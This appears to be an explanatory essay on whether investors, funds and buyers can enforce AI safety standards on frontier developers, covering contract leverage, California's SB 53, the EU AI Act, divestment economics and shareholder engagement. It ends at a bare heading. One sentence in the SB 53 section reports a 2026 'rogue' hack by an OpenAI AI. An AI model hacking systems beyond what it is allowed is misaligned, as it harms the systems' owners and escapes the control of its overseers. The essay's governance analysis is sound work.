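# Can investors and procurers enforce AI safety standards?

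## How could an investor or a customer enforce an AI safety standard?

Investors pay for an AI company's computers and staff long before sales cover the cost, and customers, from software firms to defence ministries, pay to use its models. Either group can withhold its money or attach conditions to it. Those conditions could require the company, for example, to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or to refuse to sell it for certain uses. Investors and customers have used this method before. Shareholders pressed companies to leave apartheid South Africa, clothing brands wrote labour rules for the factories that supplied them, and governments attached wage conditions to public contracts.

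In AI, investors and customers would mostly put pressure on frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People look to investors and customers largely because the laws on these companies' conduct are new and fairly limited.

### Who could do the enforcing

Venture capital (VC) funds buy stakes in young private companies, often with a board seat and contractual rights to see accounts or veto certain decisions. A fund has the most bargaining power before it signs, when it can refuse to invest or insist on a term such as a promise to publish test results. After that it relies on any board seat and rights it negotiated, and it usually cannot sell its stake quickly. The fund invests money from its limited partners (LPs), such as pension funds, universities and insurers. An LP typically has no contract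 with the AI company, but it can question the fund manager, negotiate a side letter (a private agreement giving one LP special terms) or decline to invest in the manager's next fund.

When a company lists on a stock exchange, pension funds and index funds become owners too. They can vote on directors, file shareholder proposals, and sue if the company misled them about something that mattered to the share price. A pension fund can also sell its shares, but an index fund mostly can't, because its purpose is to hold every company in a market index. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed in November 2026, and its public shares carry one vote each. But seven people, including chief executive Dario Amodei, hold 50.1% of the voting power, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026), so outside shareholders cannot outvote them even if they all agree.

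Cloud and chip companies are unusual investors because they also supply the developers they own stakes in. Amazon was to hold 14.7% of Anthropic after the listing and Google 13.7%, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), and a group of suppliers including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock. Amazon's new shares also carry no vote until it sells them. These companies' practical leverage comes from the computing they supply, since a developer that loses its chips can neither train models nor serve customers. It is unclear whether they would ever use that leverage. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, put the two cloud companies' stakes at over $300 billion and noted that both also resell Anthropic's models and sell rival AI of their own.

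A customer, whether a company or a government department, can enforce a standard without owning shares. It can refuse to buy, write safety terms into the contract, demand documents, sue for breach and cancel. Governments can also bar a seller from public contracts. In the European Union, businesses that build products on somebody else's model can also report suspected breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, to the AI Office, which supervises model developers. The Office opened a dedicated channel for these businesses in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

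### Leverage, information and motive

Enforcement requires a standard, a way to check whether a company meets it, and a penalty if it does not. For example, a supermarket that accepts only milk kept below four degrees needs a thermometer to check each delivery, and it has to be willing to send back milk that is too warm. If no other dairy is within reach, the supermarket will probably accept the warm milk.

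An investor or customer needs leverage, information and motive to enforce a safety standard on an AI developer. *Leverage* is the ability to impose a loss on the developer. That loss may be much smaller than the amount invested or spent, because the developer may find another investor or customer. *Information* is a way to see what the developer does, and how far outsiders can verify its safety claims is a hard question. *Motive* is a reason to act that is strong enough to outweigh the enforcer's own losses, since a buyer that cancels a contract also loses the product.

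An invented example shows how the three combine. A developer has revenue of $10 billion a year and keeps 60 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving the customer. Its customers want a safeguard that would cost it $400 million a year in testing and delayed releases. Among them, a hospital chain pays $100 million a year, or 1% of revenue, and a government ministry pays $3 billion, or 30%. Both threaten to cancel if the developer skips the safeguard. The developer considers only money and only the coming year. For each buyer, it multiplies the profit it would lose by the chance that the buyer discovers the breach and the chance that the buyer then cancels.

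| Buyer | Profit lost if it cancels | Chance it discovers the breach | Chance it then cancels | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital chain | $60 million | 50% | 80% | $24 million |
| Ministry | $1.8 billion | 50% | 80% | $720 million |
| Ministry that rarely sees inside the developer | $1.8 billion | 10% | 80% | $144 million |
| Ministry that cannot manage without the product | $1.8 billion | 50% | 10% | $90 million |
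| Ministry whose lost business other customers would mostly replace | $450 million | 50% | 80% | $180 million |

The developer ignores the hospital. It obeys the ministry in the second row, since $720 million is more than $400 million, but ignores it in the last three rows. Because the factors multiply, one weak factor is enough to make a threat fail, even when it comes from a customer worth almost a third of the business.

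Small buyers could act together. Seventeen hospital chains would jointly impose an expected penalty of $408 million, just enough to enforce a standard. But they would have to agree on one standard, and each would be tempted to leave the cancelling to the others. This calculation also omits reputational damage, since a well-known hospital that cancels publicly may scare off customers who never made any threat.

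### Which standards are there to enforce?

| Standard | Status in December 2026 | Penalty attached |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety frameworks | Began as voluntary policies; California law now obliges large developers to publish and follow one | Fine under SB 53 |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, 2024) | Voluntary | None |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with the AI Act, which is law | Fines under the Act |
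| California's SB 53 (2025) | Law | Up to $1 million per violation |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Voluntary US government guidance | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Voluntary international standard that outside auditors certify | Loss of the certificate |
| UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) | Not binding in themselves | None |

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it will apply if it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies each promised to publish one. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. No government gained the power to punish a company for breaking these promises.

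The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is enforced by fines and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year, which must write, publish and comply with a safety framework and make no materially false statement about their compliance. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the fine, so an investor or customer cannot sue over a violation under these provisions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies some power to check it. The weakness is that each developer writes the rules it must follow. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), California law sets no substantive standard that a model must meet before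 release.

The act has other gaps. Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and a 2026 hack by OpenAI's AI fell outside the act (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The act also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so the federal government, a very large customer, can override it by contract. New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws too (American Enterprise Institute, 2026, *Regulating the Frontier*). All three states' laws could be short-lived, because a draft bill that US senators were negotiating in September 2026 would override state AI laws while letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

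The European arrangement has more force. The code of practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and a developer that signs can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. By late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent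 safety incidents, and campaigners were urging it to go on to evaluations, market removal and fines, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that here too the developers' own criteria still partly define compliance.

The remaining three are broader. The framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001 lists what an organisation's system for managing AI should contain, so a certificate is evidence about the organisation's procedures but little evidence of whether a particular model is dangerous. The UN Guiding Principles cover human rights in any industry and apply directly to investors and buyers. Under them, a business linked to an abuse through a company it deals with should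 use its leverage to stop the abuse, try to gain leverage if it has none, and consider ending the relationship if that fails.

A voluntary standard becomes enforceable once somebody writes it into a contract, because violating it is then a breach that justifies cancelling or suing. A developer can lose more money this way than through the fines set by statute. For the invented developer with $10 billion in revenue, losing the hospital chain costs sixty times the maximum SB 53 fine for one violation. The maximum European fine would be $300 million, and the developer would lose that much profit in a year if a customer worth 5% of its revenue left.

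### The case for using markets, and the first objection

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that most work on AI governance has concentrated on regulation and international agreements and neglected four commercial mechanisms: insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence, which is the investigation an investor or buyer makes before committing money. Its premise is that AI risk is also financial risk. If a model is likely to leak data or attract lawsuits, an insurer will charge its developer more, a careful buyer will choose a competitor, and a careful investor will offer less for the shares. A developer that controls its risks gets cheaper capital and more customers, so the paper argues that these mechanisms provide enforcement without government orders.

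A buyer can also rewrite its contract terms at the next renewal, while a legislature may need years to act, and a contract can bind a developer in a country that has no AI law. Tomei, Jain and Franklin also expect demand, citing a projection that the market for reducing AI risk will reach $276 billion by 2030. But companies would spend that money largely to protect themselves, so the projection is little evidence of what they would spend to protect anybody else.

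The first objection is that investors and buyers do not bear most of the harm that a dangerous model could do. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, and markets handle externalities badly because the parties to the transaction have no reason to pay to avoid them. Suppose the developer in the example runs a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the $400 million safeguard would remove it. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, so the safeguard is well worth its cost to society. But the developer's shares are worth $100 billion in total, and shareholders can lose no more than that, so their expected loss is at most $100 million a year. On those figures, they should vote against the safeguard. A customer stands to lose even less, perhaps only the trouble of changing supplier.

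California's SB 53 makes the same distinction. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Lost share value does not count as property damage, so the act is not designed to prevent investors' losses.

The objection is weaker for investors who own shares in every listed company. A pension fund that holds 1% of each, including the developer, would bear $4 million a year of the safeguard's cost. If half of the trillion dollars in damage would fall on companies in its portfolio, its share of the expected damage is $5 million, so the safeguard is narrowly in its financial interest. The founders, whose wealth is mostly in the developer, would lose more from the safeguard than they gain. At Anthropic, the founders' side has the majority of the votes.

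Tomei, Jain and Franklin accept much of this. They treat AI risk as a market failure and do not claim that markets alone can protect society. They want policymakers to shape the market through incentives, subsidies, common standards and standardised disclosure. Liability law could motivate insurers and shareholders more than any of these, because they would have a reason to prevent damage to strangers if the developer had to pay for it. Market enforcement would then depend on legislatures, though it was attractive because legislatures are slow.

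How much the objection matters depends on the harm. A hospital has strong reason to insist that a model gets drug doses right, because errors would hurt its patients and expose it to lawsuits, but it has very little commercial reason to insist that the model refuse to help a stranger design a pathogen. Governments are the buyers most likely to care about both, since the stranger's victims could be their citizens, although the office that buys the software is seldom the one that would respond to an outbreak.

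## Does refusing to invest change what companies do?

Screening means refusing to hold, or selling, the shares or bonds of companies that fail some test. Many funds screen out tobacco or coal, and a fund worried about AI could screen out developers that publish no safety results. Screening doesn't obviously hurt the company, because another investor buys every share the fund sells and the company's cash stays the same. Economists who expect an effect look for it in the cost of capital, the return that investors demand for financing a company.

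### The theory behind screening

If a fifth of investors refuse to own a polluting company, the other four fifths must own all of it. Each of them then holds more of the company than they would choose if they only wanted to spread their risks, so they want a discount, which raises the return on the shares. A share that should pay $10 a year forever returns 8% at $125 and 8.3% at $120.

The return investors require is also the minimum the company's new projects must earn. A plant that would earn 8.2% is worth building when investors want 8%, but not when they want 8.3%. The company can accept the higher minimum and build less, or it can clean up and win back the investors who left.

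Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001), in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, turned this argument into an equilibrium model. Green investors in the model refuse to own polluters, while everybody else buys whatever offers the best return for its risk. A polluter reforms if the cheaper capital it would gain is worth more than the cost of reforming. With realistic inputs, green investors had to control more than 20% of funds before any polluter would reform. Below that threshold, their refusal only lowered polluters' share prices somewhat. The evidence at the time suggested that they controlled at most 10%.

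### How much dearer does capital get?

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, reduced the effect to a short formula. It measures how far screening widens the gap in cost of capital between the "dirty" companies that screeners avoid and the "clean" ones they keep:

Extra cost of capital ≈ MRP × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

| Term | Meaning | Value used |
|---|---|---|
| MRP | Market risk premium: the extra yearly return investors want for holding shares instead of a safe asset | 6% |
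| V | Dirty companies' share of the stock market's value | 27% |
| γ | Share of investors' wealth that screens | 2% |
| ρ | Correlation between the returns of dirty and clean shares | 0.93 |

The values come from Berk and van Binsbergen's calibration, which counts any large US company outside the FTSE4Good index as dirty. The index lists companies that pass environmental and social tests.

If nobody screened, every investor would keep 27% of their shareholdings in dirty companies. If investors with 2% of wealth sell those shares, the others must hold them all, which raises their dirty holdings to 27/98, or 27.55%. Investors charge 6% for bearing the market's risk, and 6% of the extra 0.55 percentage points is 0.033%. But they need a reward only for the risk they can't offset by holding fewer clean shares. Dirty and clean shares have a correlation of 0.93, so the share of risk they can't offset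 is 1 − 0.93², or 13.5%. Multiplying 0.033% by 13.5% gives about 0.0045%, which Berk and van Binsbergen report as 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). On a $1 billion project, the extra cost is roughly $44,000 a year.

The high correlation also explains why screening costs investors little. A fund can drop a quarter of the market and still hold a portfolio that performs much like the whole market. For the same reason, other investors will buy the dropped shares at almost the old price.

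The hypothetical developer from the previous section illustrates how many screeners it would take to change a company's behavior. Its shares are worth $100 billion, and the safeguard its customers want costs $400 million a year, or 0.4% (40 basis points) of that value. If investors put the developer in the dirty group until it adopts the safeguard, it should do so once the penalty exceeds 40 basis points. The table applies the formula with the other inputs unchanged.

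| Share of wealth that screens | Extra cost of capital (basis points) | Yearly cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | $4 million |
| 10% | 2.4 | $24 million |
| 20% | 5.5 | $55 million |
| 33% | 11 | $110 million |
| 50% | 22 | $220 million |
| 65% | 41 | $410 million |
| 80% | 88 | $880 million |

Investors holding about 65% of all wealth would have to screen. Berk and van Binsbergen find that a significant effect on companies in general would require over 80%. Fewer investors need to screen if the safeguard is cheap. This may partly explain why the threshold Heinkel and colleagues found in 2001 is so much lower, since they asked when the first polluter would find reform worthwhile.

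Berk and van Binsbergen then tested the prediction against share prices. Companies that joined the FTSE4Good index between 2002 and 2021 gained about 0.24% in price, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A one-off price change of that size implies a much smaller change in the yearly cost of capital.

### Larger estimates

The formula assumes that everyone who doesn't screen is willing to buy what the screeners sell, but index funds aren't. An index fund promises its customers the return of a published list of companies, so it holds each one in proportion to its market value and has no reason to buy more because somebody else is selling. *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices* (Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that includes index funds. In the model, green investors drop the dirtiest 50 of 500 companies over ten years, and only active investors,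 who pick their own shares, buy the shares they sell.

The result depends on how many active investors there are. When there are many active investors and few green investors, the dirtiest companies' cost of capital rises by 1 to 2 basis points, close to the earlier estimate. If index funds and similar investors make up 90% of the non-green market and green investors 15% of the total, the rise is 18 to 24 basis points. If green investors make up 30%, the rise is 41 to 49 basis points, enough to make the hypothetical developer adopt its safeguard. A 30% share is much more attainable than 65%, but it is enough only if nearly all other money is passive. Cheng and colleagues think that condition is plausible, because many supposedly active funds stay close to an index or trade rarely.

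Estimates based on actual returns vary widely. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2009 estimate by Hong and Kacperczyk that alcohol, tobacco and gambling shares return 2.5 percentage points a year more than comparable shares, and a 2024 estimate by Eskildsen and others of only 0.3 percentage points for a typical difference in greenness. Some of any such premium probably compensates investors for risks that screening didn't cause, such as lawsuits against tobacco companies or new carbon taxes.

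Managers may also act on a cost of capital that differs from the one in market prices. *Climate Capitalists* (Oh, Huber and Gormsen, 2025) examines the figures that companies themselves use. According to Columbia Business School, these come from quarterly calls in which US and European executives discussed results with investors from 2002 to 2023. Since 2016, green companies have used a cost of capital one percentage point lower than other companies have. Some energy companies, including Shell and BP, also use a lower figure for their renewable divisions than for the rest of the business.

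One percentage point is more than two hundred times Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate, and it would cost the invented developer $1 billion a year. But governments also became more concerned about climate in 2016, so the difference can't all be attributed to screening. Academics also disagreed in a survey that Gormsen, Huber and Oh cite in their slides. Of those surveyed, 21% thought green companies had cheaper capital, 23% thought they didn't, and 55% were unsure.

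In theory, screening can also change corporate decisions a lot while having a negligible effect on the cost of capital. In *Stochastic Social Preferences* (Dangl, Halling and colleagues, 2025), companies see investors' tastes changing and adjust their investment, which removes most of the price penalty. Zechner co-authored both this paper and the 2001 model. A small price effect therefore doesn't prove that screening is useless, but this argument applies only if companies expect a penalty and can avoid it by reforming.

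### What the South African boycott did to share prices

The campaign against apartheid is the best-known attempt to punish companies through their shares. Universities, pension funds and legislatures sold or banned holdings in companies that did business in South Africa. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, examined how the market values of these companies and banks changed when legislators or shareholders announced new pressure, and when companies announced they were leaving. They found little discernible effect, which they attributed to South Africa being a very small part of these companies' business.

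This is weaker evidence against boycotts than it may look. A company with 1% of its sales in a country has little to lose from a boycott, but it also gives up little by leaving, so bad publicity could be enough to make it go. Share prices would hardly move in either case. A developer such as Anthropic can't leave AI in the same way, since AI is its whole business. It could give up a particular practice, such as releasing models before testing is finished, but whether it did would depend on how much money that practice brings in.

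Screening can also make an investor's portfolio look better without improving any company. Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2023) found that socially responsible funds choose companies with lower pollution and safer workplaces. But the companies' behaviour did not change significantly when the funds had more money to invest.

### What companies do when capital gets dearer

Even if screening raised the cost of capital substantially, the theory would still require companies to respond by behaving better. Hartzmark and Shue (2024) tested this in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* with emissions data from 2002 to 2020, and found that the heaviest polluters increased their emissions when their cost of capital rose. Their 2026 version reaches the same conclusion.

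"Counterproductive Sustainable Investing" sorted over 3,000 large companies by greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of revenue and called the top fifth brown and the bottom fifth green. Brown companies emitted 261 times as much per dollar as green ones. Travelers, an insurer, emits about one ton per million dollars of revenue, while Martin Marietta, which makes building materials, emits about 1,000. If cheap capital led Travelers to stop emitting altogether, Martin Marietta could cancel the drop in emissions per dollar by emitting 0.1% more.

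Hartzmark and Shue explain the brown companies' response with a formula for a project's value. A project that pays C next year, with payments growing at rate g a year after that, is worth C/(r − g) when the cost of capital is r. Suppose a company with a 10% cost of capital must choose between two projects. Running its old kiln harder pays $10 million a year with no growth, so it is worth 10/0.10, or $100 million. A cleaner kiln pays only $5 million next year but its payments grow by 5% a year, so it is worth 5/0.05, also $100 million. If the cost of capital rises to 11%, the old kiln is worth $91 million and the cleaner one $83 million. A higher cost of capital favours projects that pay off quickly, and cleaning up usually pays off slowly. Ørsted, a Danish wind developer, cancelled two large projects off New Jersey in 2023, and the head of its US business blamed the rising cost of capital.

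To measure the effect, they estimated each company's cost of capital from its share price and profit forecasts. When that cost rose by one percentage point, brown companies emitted 6.2 more tons per million dollars of revenue, while green companies' emissions barely changed. Profits and emissions might both respond to something else, such as a recession, so the researchers ran a second test using changes in investors' demand for dividends. In years when investors favor dividends, the shares of companies that pay them rise for reasons unrelated to how the companies run their plants. Brown companies with high dividends cut emissions by an extra 43 tons per million dollars in those years. Companies close to bankruptcy raised their emissions by 40 to 75 tons.

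These effects are small compared with the roughly 1,300 tons that brown companies emit per million dollars. Raising the cost of capital by a full percentage point adds 6.2 tons, about half of one percent of that. If Berk and van Binsbergen are right that screening raises the cost of capital by only 0.44 basis points, it would add about 0.03 tons, and so would do almost no harm as well as almost no good. Screening becomes seriously counterproductive only if it pushes companies towards bankruptcy.

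Hartzmark and Shue acknowledge that a company could behave differently if it knew that reform would bring back the investors who had screened it out. But they found that sustainable funds avoided brown companies about as much whether or not those companies had recently cut emissions. That isn't useful enforcement, because the penalty stays the same after a company complies. A fund that excluded every frontier AI developer would have the same problem. Excluding only developers that hadn't published test results would give each of them a reason to publish.

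The study also measured emissions per dollar of revenue. A large enough rise in the cost of capital will shrink a company and its total emissions, which may satisfy an investor who simply wants less of an industry. The difference between shrinking a company and making it cleaner matters for AI. Testing a finished model costs money now and pays off later, if at all, so a higher cost of capital gives a developer a reason to cut testing. But training the next, more capable model is also a huge upfront expense with delayed revenue. Effective screening could therefore slow the development of more dangerous models while weakening the testing of existing ones. The emissions data don't show which effect would be larger.

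Selling also removes an owner whom managers might have tried to please. Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026), in *Influence without Activism*, followed 29 US public pension funds and the emissions of 5,241 industrial sites from 2010 to 2021. They counted a fund as green if Democrats controlled it, and isolated the effect of ownership by using changes unrelated to the polluters, such as state elections. When green funds held one more percentage point of a company's shares, its plants' emissions fell by about 3% over the next four years. One percentage point is a large change, since green funds held less than 1% of the average company, and party control is a rough measure of what a fund wants. Still, the result suggests that a green fund that sells its shares may leave the company dirtier. Whether voting works better than selling depends on the record of shareholder engagement.

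### New money and existing shares

Most screening concerns shares that already exist. When a pension fund sells these on the stock exchange, the buyer pays the fund, so the sale affects the company only through its share price. When a company issues new shares, it receives the buyers' money itself and spends it on staff and equipment. Refusing to buy new shares can therefore leave a company without cash it was counting on.

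Berk and van Binsbergen doubt that refusing to invest in a profitable project helps much, because somebody else will fund it. They see more promise in paying for worthwhile projects that lose money, because those would not happen otherwise. An AI investor could, for example, finance an independent testing organisation that will never earn a normal return.

Their doubt depends on a developer having plenty of other investors. Suppose ten investors can each put in $2 billion. If the developer needs $10 billion, six must refuse before it falls short. If it needs $18 billion, two refusals are enough. Investors can therefore hold a developer to a standard more easily when it needs more money, provided the pool of investors doesn't grow as fast as its needs. Even if the developer still raises enough, the remaining investors can ask for a lower price or better terms because it has fewer alternatives.

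### Could screening work on AI developers?

So far the pool of investors has grown. When Anthropic listed, its suppliers agreed to buy stock alongside the public. These suppliers are unlikely to join a boycott, since some of the money they invest returns to them as orders for chips and computing. Investors have even less influence over Google DeepMind. Google owns it and can pay for its research out of advertising profits, so an investor can't refuse to finance the AI work without refusing to invest in the whole company. Screening would put the most pressure on developers that depend on outside money and could give self-financed rivals an advantage, whatever their safety record.

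For existing shares, the formula gives a rough idea of the pressure. AI developers would make up much less of the market than the dirty quarter, which weakens the effect, but their shares probably swing more and follow the market less closely, which strengthens it. Suppose listed frontier developers make up 2% of the market's value, have shares twice as volatile as the market, and have a correlation of 0.6 with everything else. The full version of the formula multiplies the result by the ratio of the developers' variance to the market's, which is four here. If investors holding 2% of wealth refuse to own these shares, the developers' cost of capital rises by about 0.6 basis points. If investors holding 20% refuse, it rises by about 8. These inputs are guesses, but they would have to be far off for a small group of such investors to matter.

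Refusing to invest becomes harder when a developer joins a major index, because every fund that tracks the index must then buy the shares, whatever its manager thinks of the developer's safety record. The index provider decides which companies to include. The funds usually buy from existing shareholders, so the developer receives none of that money directly, but the guaranteed demand supports the price at which it can sell more shares later.

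An investor who objects can choose a fund that follows a narrower index, but few have done so. According to Berk and van Binsbergen's slides, index funds built on environmental and social criteria held just over $200 billion, when all index funds and similar exchange-traded funds held $12 trillion. If far more money moved to indexes that left out developers without adequate safeguards, the remaining index funds would not buy the shares being sold, so active investors would have to buy them all. They could demand a much larger discount than the simple formula predicts.

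## Does shareholder engagement change what companies do?

Investors can press a company to change, which they call engagement, but they give up their votes if they sell their shares. Index funds mostly can't sell, so engagement is almost their only way to press a company.

### How a request escalates

Engagement usually starts with a letter or a private meeting. For example, a pension fund that wants an AI developer to publish its safety test results might write to the board and ask to meet a director. If the company refuses, the fund can look for other shareholders who want the same thing and ask again with them.

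If that fails, the fund can file a shareholder proposal, a short resolution that all shareholders vote on at the annual meeting. Most of these proposals are advisory in the United States, so managers may legally ignore one that passes. But managers often offer part of what the fund wants if it withdraws the proposal, because they want to avoid the embarrassment.

The fund can also vote against directors, such as the head of the committee that oversees risk. Directors who stand unopposed usually keep their seats, so such a vote is mostly a public rebuke. A more serious step is a proxy fight, in which the investor nominates rival candidates and campaigns for other shareholders' votes. Any candidates who win get a say in choosing the chief executive and approving the budget. Proxy fights are expensive, and a fund with 1% of the shares has leverage only if managers believe that many other shareholders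 might side with it.

### Why voting could work better than selling

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) uses a mathematical model to compare shareholder voting with selling shares. Each company in the model either does harm worth *h* to the rest of the world or pays *d* to become clean. Investors own tiny slices of many companies. Some care a little about other people, and count each dollar a stranger gains or loses as λ dollars of their own. With λ at 0.01, an investor would give up $1 to save strangers more than $100. The model assumes that everybody knows *h* and *d* and that the shareholders' vote is binding.

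An investor who owns a fraction *s* of a company votes to clean it up if

λ × [h − (1 − s) × d] > s × d

The left side is the harm avoided minus what the other shareholders pay, all multiplied by λ. The right side is the investor's share of the cost. For a small investor, *s* is almost zero, so the right side is too. That investor votes for any clean-up that is worth more than it costs, even if λ is tiny, as long as it isn't zero. If most shareholders are like this, the vote produces the result an impartial planner would choose.

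Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with DuPont, which in 1984 chose to release a toxic chemical called PFOA into the Ohio River instead of burning it. Burning it would have cost $19 million, and the pollution did an estimated $350 million of damage. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of the company, so burning the chemical would have cost them $3.8 million. They would have voted for it only if they valued a stranger's dollar at more than about one cent. Someone with $500,000 spread across the whole US stock market would have paid 19 cents. The family's role in this example is hypothetical, since there is no evidence that they took part in the decision.

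The same calculation applies to the hypothetical AI developer, whose $400 million safeguard prevents $1 billion of expected damage a year. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company would pay $400 a year, and would vote for the safeguard even if they cared very little about others. A founder who owns 10% would pay $40 million a year, and would vote for it only if they valued a stranger's dollar at more than six cents of their own money.

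In the model, selling shares works less well than voting because each seller makes a personal sacrifice, while selfish investors buy the shares and undo most of the effect. Unless the most altruistic investors are willing to pay most of the cost of the clean-up themselves, nobody sells and no company changes. Sellers would also like to buy back shares in the remaining dirty companies once the others have reformed, because those companies are more profitable and their shares cost the same. Companies that foresee this have no reason to take the threat of selling seriously. A vote avoids the problem because, like a tax, it makes the shareholders who lost pay their share too.

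### Where the voting argument breaks down

The result depends on most shareholders caring at least slightly. If most are purely selfish, they vote down every costly clean-up, and selling becomes the better strategy, though it usually falls short too. The votes also have to be spread widely. Broccardo and colleagues say engagement is infeasible at Facebook, for example, because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. Anthropic's founders and their allies are in a similar position. But founder control could also help safety, since a founder who values a stranger's dollar at more than six cents could impose a safeguard that selfish shareholders would reject.

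Funds cast most of the votes, on behalf of people whose views they rarely know. Many fund managers also think their legal duty to clients is to seek the best financial return, which would rule out voting for a safeguard that lowers profits. Savers can move their money to a fund that votes the way they want. Filing proposals also costs money. If a proposal in the DuPont case had cost $1 million, savers would have paid a fund to file it only if they valued a stranger's dollar at more than 0.3 cents of their own money. That threshold is low, but much higher than the one for voting.

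The assumption that everybody knows the harm and the cost is probably the model's least realistic one for AI. A river's pollution can be measured, at least afterwards, but shareholders of an AI developer would be voting on the chance of a disaster that has never happened, using information that mostly comes from the company. Real votes are also weaker than the model's binding ones, and they have been hard to win. The share of environmental and social proposals that won a majority rose from 3% in 2016 to 20% in the first half of 2021, and support has fallen since.

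### How often companies say yes

The most detailed record of private engagement comes from one large asset manager committed to responsible investing. In *Active Ownership*, Karakaş (2015) describes a study with Elroy Dimson and Xi Li of the manager's approaches to 613 US listed companies between 1999 and 2009. The approaches made up 2,152 sequences of contacts, each successful if the company made the change the manager wanted.

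| | Environmental and social requests | Governance requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 1,252 | 900 |
| Success rate | 13% | 24% |
| Average contacts per sequence | 3.7 | 2.2 |

Successful engagements took almost a year and a half on average. Companies were more likely to agree to a change if they worried about their reputation, could afford the change and had room to improve. Engagements were also more likely to succeed if the manager worked with other investors, especially on environmental and social matters.

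In the year after the first contact, the shares of companies that agreed beat those of similar-sized companies by 7.1%. The shares of companies that refused had no unusual returns. The researchers conclude that engagement helps shareholders when it succeeds and doesn't hurt them when it fails. However, companies may agree more readily when business is already going well, which would explain some of the gain.

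The price rise suggests that most of the changes were cheap or profitable. The invented developer's safeguard, by contrast, would cost $400 million a year forever. If investors want an 8% return, that takes $5 billion off the company's value, or 5% off its share price. The 13% success rate is therefore probably too optimistic for such a request. The figure is also old, and *The Quiet and the Compliant* (2026), a paper on companies in high-risk regions, points out that most of the evidence for engagement predates the peak of the campaign against ESG investing.

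### Changing companies or choosing them

Socially responsible funds own better-behaved companies. Heath and colleagues attribute this to a selection effect (the funds chose companies that already behaved well) rather than a treatment effect (the funds improved the companies).

Heath and colleagues reported in slides from 2022 that 81% of these funds claim to engage with companies to improve their environmental and social behaviour, but they found little evidence that the funds used shareholder proposals to do it. The researchers call this "impact washing". The funds do hold the kind of companies they advertise, but savers who expect them to change how those companies behave will be disappointed.

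The findings of Heath and colleagues are compatible with the 18% overall success rate in *Active Ownership*. That study followed a manager that worked unusually hard at engagement and contacted companies repeatedly, while Heath and colleagues looked at socially responsible funds in general. An investor who wants influence would do better to ask a fund for its record of requests and outcomes than to rely on its label.

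The largest owners may have some influence even though they rarely vote against company management. *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (Azar, Duro and colleagues, 2020) studied about 8,000 companies and the three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. The three met most often with large, heavily polluting companies in which they had big stakes. The emissions data cover 2005 to 2018. Among companies in the main MSCI share index, those where the three fund managers owned one standard deviation more of the shares emitted about 2% less afterwards.

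The managers might have owned more of the companies whose emissions were falling anyway. To check, the researchers used the boundary between two US stock indexes, the Russell 1000 for the largest companies and the Russell 2000 for the next largest. Companies near the boundary are similar, but index funds buy more of those that land in the Russell 2000. Companies that gained index-fund ownership this way later cut their emissions.

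The evidence of influence is fairly good, but the influence is small. BlackRock met with 1,458 companies in a single year, so most of them probably got little more than a conversation. The effect was also stronger in the later years, when the three managers had publicly committed to environmental goals, and they can drop those commitments.

### Engine No. 1 and Exxon

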